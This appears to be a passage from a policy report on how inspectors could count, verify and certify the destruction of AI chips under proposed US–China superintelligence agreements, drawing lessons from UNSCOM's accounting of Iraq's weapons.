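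The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI took 25 per cent as its central value, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, though one of its footnotes gives 60 as the upper end. A simplified version of the calculation shows the effect. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 160,000 |
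| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1,300,000 |

Epoch AI based its central value partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The comparisons are reasonable, since catching one offender often exposes earlier offences, but they provide little evidence about chips.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, some of whom sold a few dozen chips a month and others thousands at a time. Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each dealer, and raised the result to allow for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The results, in H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, were:

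| | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| **Combined** | **660,000** | **290,000–1.6 million** |

The two methods' ranges overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but ranges this wide would overlap even if one central estimate were quite wrong. The combined range is narrower because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and both methods depend heavily on what journalists happened to find.

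Earlier estimates are similar, but they are not independent either. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and projected a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model for its resale estimate.

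Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by buying them legally or making them. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Inspectors in China would therefore start from a figure that might be wrong by more than a million H100-equivalents, even before anyone reported chips lost or destroyed.

### Chips that China makes

Customs records don't cover chips that stay in the country where they were made. Outsiders have to estimate the output of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, from what its suppliers can produce. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. It thought the figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei could not get foreign memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities.

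An error in this estimate would hardly change the world total, but it could change China's total considerably. If Huawei made twice as much as outsiders thought, the Chinese total would omit half of Huawei's output.

Because Huawei depends on foreign memory, inspectors could estimate the most processors it could have made by dividing the memory it had bought by the amount each processor needs. UNSCOM drew a similar limit from Iraq's imported growth media. The estimate would have the same weaknesses as UNSCOM's, because Huawei might have bought memory that nobody traced or might obtain more from Chinese factories.

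### Laws to track the chips

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). As of 18 November, it was still not law, but negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

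The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, which an earlier draft, the US House of Representatives' *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), also listed:

- **Audits:** periodic inspections or inventories at the site the buyer named.
- **Certificates:** statements by American companies that all the chips under their control are accounted for.
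- **Location checks:** signals between the chip and a trusted server at a known place. The delay limits how far away the chip can be.

Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that periodic audits give owners time to prepare, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random. The alleged use of dummy servers supports this objection. Location checks would be harder to fool with a dummy, but companies disagree about whether such checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing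 in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules extending its licence requirements to chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Licence applications should give the American government its own record of new shipments to these countries, which it could compare with the sales and customs figures.

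Both measures apply to chips that cross a border from now on. They would add little to the record of chips already in China, and they do not cover chips that China makes or that American companies keep at home. Even a chip with a working location check might stop sending a signal, either because it failed or because its owner unplugged it and moved it somewhere without a connection. The record would look the same in both cases.

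## 2025 to 2026: what proposed AI agreements say about counting and destroying chips

One way to deal with chips that stop responding is to count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this rule as part of a draft treaty. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and would enforce the limit by tracking the chips.

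In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a rival proposal called Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Some AI safety researchers have also discussed a much simpler deal, in which each country would destroy a fraction of its chips once AI reached an agreed level of ability.

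No government has adopted any of these proposals. They differ in what a country would have to declare, how others would check the declaration, how a chip could be removed from the count, and how many chips could go uncounted.

### The starting declaration

The MIRI draft would give each country 120 days to find its AI chips, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a task. For each group, the government would register the location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers "where available". It would update the register at least every 90 days.

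The Security Council gave Iraq fifteen days to submit its first declaration, but Iraq did not have to move anything by then. Scher and colleagues expect that locating the large data centres would take days or weeks, but say that moving smaller groups of chips could take longer, because the receiving data centres might need to build more space first. They also consider staged deadlines, with data centres that have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents complying within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within another thirty. But this would give a state more time to hide its smaller sites, and in 1991 Iraq needed about two weeks to decide what to leave out of its declaration.

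The register would list the chips a country has, but the draft's article on existing chips does not require a history of what it bought, sold or scrapped earlier. UNSCOM needed that kind of history for its material balance. If a government reported that it had shredded 50,000 chips the month before the treaty took effect, the destruction would have broken no rule and produced no certificate. Investigators could still compare the register with distributors' sales records, which Scher and colleagues expect governments to use when they look for chips within their own borders.

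Plan A also relies on declared sites. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary by another publisher, auditors would check chips at approved locations called "whitesites", and each country would open its activities to the other.

Neither plan would require anyone to register a phone or a laptop. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. It also argues that combining hundreds of small chips to match an H100 would be very inefficient, because the chips have limited memory and data takes time to move between them. The list would therefore be much shorter than a list of all computers, whereas Iraq's biological programme had no similar way to separate the items that mattered from ordinary ones.

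### How others would check it

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would visit the declared facilities, compare the chips with the documents and accompany local officials when chips are moved. A country would have to announce each transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the coalition's technical body.

The draft would also have inspectors follow new chips from the factory to installation in a declared facility. Monitoring would start with the production of processors and the high-bandwidth memory they need, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the memory. They acknowledge that China's own supply chain is an exception. If the monitoring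 worked, the *made* entry for new chips would be more reliable than anything UNSCOM had, but the monitoring would not help with chips that left the factory before the treaty.

MIRI's earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of confirming where chips are. Physical inspections could begin at once but require access to data centres, while electronic checks built into the chips would let inspectors confirm locations remotely. The draft treaty relies on inspectors at first because its authors think secure electronic methods are probably two to five years away.

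Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are doing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for checking what chips are used for are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The MIRI draft has a similar fallback. If inspectors cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

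None of this finds a data centre that a government has left off its list. Some verification researchers treat that as a separate task and propose six largely independent layers of checks, starting with features of the chips themselves. Each layer, fully built, should be able to verify compliance alone. The approach is sensible if the layers fail independently. But old chips that never appeared in the sales records might also lack the security features that another layer depends on, in which case both layers would miss them.

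For suspected hidden sites, the MIRI draft relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are inspections of places a country has not declared. The draft's governing council, initially only the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, so on that wording either country might be able to block an inspection of its own sites. Iraq had no vote on where inspectors went, though it could delay them at the gate.

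Scher and colleagues expect that the owners of military and intelligence sites may not want any monitoring, a problem that Iraq's presidential sites also raised. The draft therefore allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and uses more automated checks there.

### How chips leave the account

Under the MIRI draft, "Parties do not destroy AI chips without oversight." Owners would have to use an approved method under supervision, and each destruction would produce a certificate. Broken, surplus and retired chips would count as functional until that certificate was issued.

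The draft repeats a ban that the Security Council imposed on Iraq, and that Iraq ignored, against destruction without supervision. It adds a fixed consequence for the count. A country that shredded chips without a witness could not remove them from the register, so claiming that they were gone would not lower its total. There was no such default for Iraq's missiles, and UNSCOM spent years arguing about whether to accept each entry.

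The draft treats other doubts the same way. Chips whose use inspectors cannot verify must be switched off, and factories they cannot monitor must stop production. The inspected country bears the burden of proof, but the immediate penalty for failing to meet it applies only to those chips or that factory. Unexplained gaps in Iraq's accounts counted against lifting a ban on all its oil exports. A smaller and more predictable penalty should make it easier to admit a mistake. But inspectors cannot switch off a chip that nobody can show them, and the article on existing chips has no rule for that case. It also has no separate rule for theft, or for a fire that leaves too little to certify.

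The draft also bans salvaging or reselling parts from scrapped hardware without permission. Otherwise, an owner could strip out useful parts before scrapping the hardware, as Iraq might have done with its missiles' gyroscopes.

Inspectors would certify destruction routinely and on a large scale. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so inspectors might have to witness the disposal of most of today's stock within that time. The draft leaves the details of the destruction method and the certificate to an unwritten annex.

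The proposal cites precedents such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships to be scrapped, and the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Neither its articles on chips nor the notes to them mention Iraq, although Iraq is the clearest example of what the disposal rule is meant to prevent.

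Plan A's scenario includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could wreck the other's data centres if the deal broke down. Inspectors who returned after such an attack would have trouble counting the destroyed chips, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's bombed rockets.

The simplest proposal is an agreement only to destroy chips. Its supporters argue that inspectors can easily see whether somebody has destroyed a chip, but not whether a working chip is helping to build a more capable AI. They accept that a broader deal would be better if it worked, because it would leave the chips available for safety research and ordinary business. A critic of the comparison with nuclear disarmament pointed out that even old AI chips have civilian uses, whereas surplus warheads have almost none.

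Witnesses at such an event would know how many chips had been destroyed, but not how many remained. UNSCOM was in this position in July 1991, when it watched Iraq destroy only the missiles it had declared. Each country would also have a reason to offer its oldest chips first and to understate its stock so that it had fewer chips to destroy. Setting the fraction in H100-equivalents instead of chips would deal with the problem of old chips, but not with understated stocks.

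### How much may go uncounted

The MIRI draft lets people keep groups of chips below the 16-H100 limit without monitoring, as long as they do not combine or move them to avoid detection. The article does not cap the number of such groups in a country. The authors do not expect many loose chips to remain once governments have registered the larger groups.

They chose the limit mainly because of how long a small group of chips would take to train a model. The draft bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models had used by August 2025. By the authors' calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that total. A larger hidden group would need proportionally less time if it ran equally efficiently, but would be easier to find:

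| H100-equivalents in one place | Chance of finding them, according to the authors | Time to reach the banned total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | about 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | about 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably good | just over a day |
| 100,000 | Very good | about 3 hours |

The worrying group sizes are in the middle of the table. A hidden group of 1,000 chips could break the training limit in under two weeks, and the authors do not know whether anyone would find it. The draft's legal limit is therefore much stricter than what they are confident governments could enforce. The limit is still useful because someone who knows of an illegal group can report it, but it is not an estimate of how many chips would go uncounted.

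Under Plan A, the two governments would aim to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to its summary. That is far beyond what public records allow now. Epoch AI's figures for China's stock at the end of 2025 ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Auditors can count the chips at approved sites exactly, but to work out what percentage is untracked, they also have to estimate how many chips exist, using production and sales.

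In one branch of the scenario, a country uses hidden chips for a covert project. At the start of 2029, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide. The scenario predicts slow progress, because computing power is one of the main drivers of AI research. It also predicts, with less confidence, that other countries would very likely detect a project of this size. The project would have only 0.25% of the world's computing power, so a country could run it even if the tracking target had been met. It would also have less computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers had already taken to China by the end of 2025.

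Parts of Plan A depend on technology that does not exist yet. According to the summary, the verification tools would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that no one could build up computing power that others could not track for about ten years. The day after publication, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that the authors still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy, and listed open questions about whether the plan was feasible and desirable.

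One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that controlling large data centres would not be enough, because researchers might publish a training method efficient enough to work on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow such progress. The objection also matters for counting chips, because every improvement in training methods lets an uncounted chip do more. A number of uncounted chips that was safe to tolerate in 2029 might be too many in 2035.

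A third reader would have preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily instead of letting countries build many more data centres. That would also help with counting, because a plan that tracks a fixed share of all chips misses more of them as the total grows. A commenter also noted that the American and Chinese governments could probably run secret projects with more hardware and knowledge than any private group. Inspectors may therefore learn little from how well a country polices its own companies, because its government could be hiding chips itself.

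The proposal to destroy a fraction of the chips has led to the most specific dispute over numbers. One supporter thought that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5 per cent, which would be enough for a basic version of the deal. The supporter argued that countries would not start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records would exist for most of them. An opponent pointed out that two published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by 50 per cent, and doubted that intelligence agencies would soon do better than independent researchers. Each government might also reasonably distrust production records written by the other's chipmakers.

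The evidence favours the opponent for now, at least on China. Epoch AI's range extends about 30 per cent either side of its midpoint. Intelligence agencies have sources that Epoch AI lacks, but traders who smuggle chips already have a reason to falsify the ordinary records that the 5 per cent figure depends on. A negotiated exchange of records could improve the estimate considerably.

The larger the share of their chips the two countries destroy, the more accurate the count has to be. If a country has 100 chips, hides 5 and destroys half of the other 95, it keeps 52.5 instead of 50. If it destroys 90 per cent of the 95, it keeps 14.5 instead of 10, which is 45 per cent more than intended.

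*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) discusses the unequal burden of proof that arises when a state has to show that it is not doing something. It treats how certain the other side must be as one of the political choices in designing an agreement. The Amorim panel took much the same view of Iraq when it called the acceptable level of uncertainty a policy judgement.

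Governments have failed to agree on such a level before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on arms control and AI, begins in early 1963, when a single number separated the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests. That year's treaty instead left out underground tests, which Scher and colleagues note were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly exempt small groups of chips, or set its first limit at a size that both sides already know how to find.

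### US–China talks in late 2026

Actual diplomacy had not reached any of these questions. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which match closely apart from that term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it had begun.

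Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment concerns how armies use AI, and each side can make it without knowing how many chips the other has.

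Chips came up mainly as a trade dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the large disagreements that remained. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new American restrictions on chips as a test of the improved relations. The dispute could make a joint count harder to negotiate, because a Chinese register with serial numbers would also let American investigators identify smuggled chips. None of the commitments the two governments had announced by early December required either of them to declare its chips or let anyone in to count them.

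## Applying the Iraqi case: a chip account with an unwitnessed destruction claim

No government has yet had to balance an account of its AI chips, so the numbers in this example are invented. A state joins an agreement that limits chips. Its suppliers' records show that it imported 1,000,000. It declares that it made another 300,000, and outside experts estimate its output at 300,000, give or take 60,000. Inspectors count 1,150,000 chips in its data centres. The state says that it scrapped 50,000 failed chips and destroyed another 100,000, without outside witnesses, before the agreement took effect. For simplicity, every chip is as powerful as an H100.

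| | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 1,000,000 | Suppliers' records |
| Made | 300,000 | The state's declaration; an outside estimate of 240,000–360,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | −50,000 | The state's word |
| Destroyed | −100,000 | The state's word |
| **Should remain** | **1,150,000** | |
| **Counted** | **1,150,000** | Inspectors |

The account balances exactly, but that is weak evidence that it is true. The state knew how many chips the inspectors would find and could choose a figure for destroyed chips that made up the difference, as Iraq seems to have done with its lost peptone. About one in nine of the chips the state ever had is gone, and its own claim is the only evidence of what happened to them.

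### Remains and failure rates

Suppose the state takes inspectors to the yard where it dumped the destroyed chips. They find broken circuit boards with legible serial numbers for 70,000 chips. Each number appears only once and is on a supplier's or factory's list. The processors are still attached, which matters because someone could otherwise have moved a working processor to another board before breaking the old one. The inspectors can accept these 70,000 much as UNSCOM accepted the engines of 83 missiles. The other 30,000 went through an industrial shredder.

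Inspectors have no failed chips to examine, because the owners sold them to recyclers over several years. They can only ask whether the state's figure of 50,000 is plausible. If the state's 1,300,000 chips have run for 18 months on average, their total running time is 1.95 million chip-years. If owners scrap 1.8 per cent of their chips a year, they would have scrapped about 35,000 by now, or 15,000 fewer than the state reports.

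The scrapping rate is the weak point in this calculation. Much of the public evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 graphics processors that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the processors' average life before failure at 2.8 years and derives a failure rate of about 30 per cent a year. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, points to a much lower rate. Of the 19,319 processors in its data, 4,220, or about 22 per cent, had failed in one of two ways. If the average processor served for three to six years, that works out to 4 to 8 per cent a year. *GATE*'s calculation would be sound only if every processor had run until it failed, and most apparently had not.

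Cooling makes a large difference too. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, points out that over 95 per cent of the processors in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived for three years. Newer chips run hotter, and SpaceDaily reported that Meta had found a failure rate of 9 per cent a year in a study of its Llama AI model. Applied to the example, these rates give:

| Evidence | Failures a year | Expected failures in the example |
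|---|---|---|
| Titan, best-cooled processors | under 1.7% | under 33,000 |
| Titan, all processors | 4–8% | 80,000–160,000 |
| Meta | 9% | 175,000 |
| *GATE* | 30% | 585,000 |

The 1.8 per cent rate used to calculate the figure of 35,000 is near the bottom of this range. A cautious inspector has reason to start there, because too high a rate benefits the state. A failure also does not always put a chip permanently out of use, since the same position in Titan could fail several times. At Meta's rate, all 50,000 failures would look plausible, but so would 150,000, and the state could have explained every missing chip as a breakdown. Like UNMOVIC's estimates of fermenter capacity, a failure rate gives only an upper limit.

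Records of individual failures would be better evidence. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) describes data on the Titan supercomputer drawn from repeated inventories and error logs, which gave each processor's serial number, location, type of failure and length of service. With such logs, a state could show when a chip developed a fault and when it dropped out of the inventory. Faking the logs afterwards would take some care, because real failures form patterns. In Titan, failures were more common at the top of each cabinet, furthest from the cold air, and neighbouring cabinets had similar failure rates. An AI model could probably imitate these patterns, so inspectors should prefer copies of the logs that somebody outside the state's control has held since before the agreement.

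The inspectors have now accepted 105,000 of the 150,000 losses. The 45,000 they have not verified are 30,000 shredded chips and 15,000 reported failures. An inspector who did not accept failure rates as evidence would have 80,000 unverified losses.

### The uncertainty about production

The 45,000 unverified chips are fewer than the possible error in domestic production. Subtracting the chips counted and the losses accepted from everything the state acquired gives the number unaccounted for:

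**1,000,000 + made − 1,150,000 − 105,000 = made − 255,000**

| Actual production | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|
| 240,000 | −15,000 |
| 300,000 | 45,000 |
| 360,000 | 105,000 |

A negative result is impossible, so if the state really made only 240,000 chips, the inspectors have accepted some losses that never happened or missed some imports. The last line is more worrying because a state that made 360,000 chips and declared 300,000 could hide 60,000 while telling the truth about every chip it scrapped or destroyed.

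If inspectors verified all 150,000 losses, the most chips the state could be hiding would fall from 105,000 to 60,000. The remaining 60,000 comes from uncertainty about production. Halving that uncertainty, without verifying any losses, would lower the maximum to 75,000. Inspectors should therefore ask for factory records as well as remains, and check the records against what foreign companies sold the factory.

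The example is also generous about imports, which it treats as known exactly, although smuggling makes China's real imports very uncertain.

### Why deeper cuts need a better count

Now suppose the agreement requires the state to destroy part of its declared stock. Let *h* be the share of its true stock that it hides, and *c* the share of the declared stock that it destroys. The share of the true stock that it keeps is

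**(1 − c)(1 − h) + h**

The agreement intended it to keep 1 − c, so the excess is h × c. For 5 per cent hidden and a 90 per cent cut, the formula gives the 14.5 per cent mentioned earlier, instead of 10. The excess itself grows fairly slowly as the cut deepens, but the legal stock shrinks fast, and the hidden chips become a large part of what is left. If all 45,000 unverified chips in the example still exist, the result is:

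| Cut to the declared stock | Declared chips left | Chips actually left | Hidden share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,150,000 | 1,195,000 | 4% |
| 50% | 575,000 | 620,000 | 7% |
| 90% | 115,000 | 160,000 | 28% |
| 99% | 11,500 | 56,500 | 80% |

The formula can also be turned round to find how good a count each cut requires. If the parties can tolerate a remainder one-tenth larger than intended, the hidden share must be no more than

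**0.1 × (1 − c) ÷ c**

For a 50 per cent cut, that is 10 per cent, and the state in the example would pass even if it were hiding 105,000 chips. For a 90 per cent cut, it is 1.1 per cent, or about 13,000 chips, and the state could be far over the limit. The parties could start with a cut that their count can support and make deeper cuts only once they have better evidence.

The excess they can tolerate depends on what the hidden chips could do. Based on the training times that Scher and colleagues give for smaller groups of chips, 45,000 H100s working together would reach their draft treaty's limit in about six hours.

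The parties could instead count the 45,000 unverified chips as existing. The state's total would then be 1,195,000, and after a 90 per cent cut it could keep 119,500. If the state really did destroy the 45,000, they would still count towards that limit, so it could keep only 74,500 working chips, instead of the 115,000 it would have kept if the inspectors had believed it. An honest state with poor records would therefore lose 40,500 chips. This is a large loss, but the state can predict it and can reduce it by finding more evidence.

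### What is left of a shredded chip

Shredding causes trouble for inspectors because it is meant to leave nothing identifiable. The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires the agency's staff and contractors to remove labels and markings from solid-state devices, then grind the devices in an approved machine or burn them at more than 500°C. They should also work in bulk where feasible and mix the debris. Following these instructions removes nearly every kind of evidence that UNSCOM used to count missile engines.

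Repeated grinding can go further. In *Pulverization of waste printed circuit boards*, Hino, Narahara and colleagues (2003) ground about 95 per cent of boards carrying chips into particles smaller than 106 micrometres, roughly the width of a hair. Inspectors could weigh and analyse such a powder but not count the chips that went into it, and a state might produce much the same powder from old office computers.

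Even a witness can be fooled if the destruction happens inside a closed machine. Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *An Economical Method for Securely Disintegrating Solid-State Drives Using Blenders*, point out that someone could build a disintegrator that keeps whole drives inside and releases powder from something else. The drives' owner cannot see into the steel chamber, and powder from earlier jobs coats the inside. They used household blenders with transparent jars, which let a camera record the grinding, and sieved the powder afterwards. The suitable models took less than 20 minutes per drive. At 20 minutes each, one blender running continuously would need almost four years to grind 100,000 drives, so destroying chips at that scale would require a larger machine that is just as easy to see into.

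A chip may also carry an electronic ID number that survives the removal of its label. The number typically records the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc from which the chip was cut) and the chip's position on it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. Manufacturers write it into permanent memory during testing. SC Magazine's *detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* says that nobody can normally alter the number, but that not every chip has one. It is unclear whether a laboratory could read the number from a broken piece of silicon, so inspectors should read it while the chip still works.

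Owners may not need to grind the processor. The large memories beside an AI processor are dynamic memory, which loses its contents within an hour once the power is removed. Under the NSA manual, removing the power is enough to clear this type of memory. An owner could grind any permanent memory on the board and leave the processor broken but recognisable.

### Rules for destroying chips

An agreement could avoid most of these problems by setting the procedure before anyone destroys a chip. The owner should announce the place and date early enough for inspectors to photograph the site beforehand and attend the destruction. Photographs exposed many of Iraq's false dates, but only where someone had taken them at the right time. Scher and colleagues allow emergency transfers of chips without the usual notice, provided that the owner reports them as soon as practicable. There is less reason to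 allow this exception for destruction, since the owner can keep a broken chip in a locked room until inspectors arrive.

With the notice, the owner should file a list of serial numbers and electronic IDs that it cannot change later. UNSCOM got such a list for the imported missiles from their supplier. On the day of the destruction, inspectors should switch on the chips and compare their IDs with the list, because anyone can copy a label onto a dummy. If a chip no longer works, they would have to identify it by its markings, which is less secure.

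Inspectors can't attend every disposal when there are millions of chips, but they can attend some at random. For this to work, the owner must file the list of chips and bring them to the site before learning whether anyone will come. Otherwise, an owner who planned to keep the chips would destroy real ones only when inspectors were present.

The destruction method should leave one recognisable piece of each chip. A press could, for example, punch through the processor but leave the marking at its edge intact. UNSCOM could not account for about 500 R-400 bombs because Iraq had destroyed them too thoroughly. Recognisable pieces also let inspectors check a large claim with a small sample. Suppose the state says it has kept the remains of all 100,000 destroyed chips, but 30,000 are missing. If inspectors name 20 serial numbers at random, the chance that the state can produce all 20 is 0.7²⁰,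 or less than one in a thousand. If only 1,000 were missing, inspectors would have to name about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

The owner and the inspectors should then keep remains under joint seal, so that a second laboratory can test the same pieces if there is a dispute like the one over VX on Iraq's warheads. Storage should not be a great burden, since the processors from 100,000 chips would probably fit in a shipping container.

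Mistakes will still happen, and an amnesty for late corrections would give officials a reason to report them. Suppose somebody finds 10,000 of the supposedly shredded chips in a warehouse. Reporting them would cut the unverified number to 35,000, but without an amnesty the safest course for that person might be to destroy them quietly, which would make the account permanently wrong. The Iraqi scientists who dumped anthrax near a palace faced a similar choice and said nothing for twelve years. The amnesty should protect individuals as well as the state, but it should apply only if the state produces the chips or their remains and comes forward before inspectors ask. Otherwise a state could hide chips and confess only when it was about to be caught.

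### Supervised destruction in other treaties

Arms treaties have long used notice, lists and witnesses. The OPCW oversees and verifies the destruction of its members' chemical weapons and the plants that made them, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Under the first START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted routine and short-notice inspections. At some sites, inspectors from the other side stayed around the clock and could check every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. Such checks work well for missiles but much less well for chips, because a chip is small enough to fit in a coat pocket.

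The number of items also differs greatly. Scher and colleagues note that START required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The state in the example says it destroyed 25 times that many chips, so a chip agreement would have to rely more on sampling.

Witnesses can also lose their access. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections under New START, a later treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits, but each found it harder to check the other. Once inspectors leave, their count of existing weapons goes out of date, but the missiles they saw destroyed are still gone. This is a reason to carry out agreed cuts early, while inspectors have good access.

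Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type that he reviewed, although undetected violations would not appear in that record. Under weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Supervising the destruction of declared items likewise does not reveal undeclared ones.

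### How chips differ from Iraq's weapons

The small number of chipmakers is probably the inspectors' greatest advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips because it would be too large and complex. If inspectors control all new production, a hidden stock can't grow, and they need to find it only once. Iraq, by contrast, could have grown new anthrax in a vaccine factory.

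A hidden stock of chips also loses value with age, though people disagree about how fast. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, puts the useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced what appears to be the same claim to an anonymous, paid interview. He counters that Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020. Half of a hidden stock would still work after about seven years at Meta's failure rate, but after little more than two at the rate in *GATE*. A state that cites a high failure rate to support its claim that it scrapped chips is therefore also arguing that any chips it has hidden will soon be useless.

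Most owners replace chips before they fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an old chip becomes uneconomical once newer ones do much more work for the same electricity. This would be of limited help to inspectors, because an agreement that restricted new chips would remove the competition that makes old ones obsolete. A government running a secret project might also keep using old chips despite the electricity cost. The steady disposal of old chips also makes false claims of scrapping easier to hide among true ones.

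Because AI chips have lawful uses, finding one in a university or a bank doesn't prove a violation, as finding a warhead filled with anthrax would have in Iraq. But lawful use also helps inspectors, because businesses keep invoices, tax records and insurance policies for their chips and rarely destroy things they can sell. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 new H100s would cost about $3 billion. Inspectors should therefore be more suspicious of a state that says it destroyed working chips than they were of Iraq, which had no lawful buyer for its weapons. The claim would be easier to believe if the chips were old or export rules prevented their sale.

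AI chips are traded in such large numbers that an exact count is unrealistic. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest but still leave something like a million untraced. Inspectors do not have to find every chip, though, because one missing chip can do very little on its own, unlike a missing shell of nerve agent, which could kill many people.

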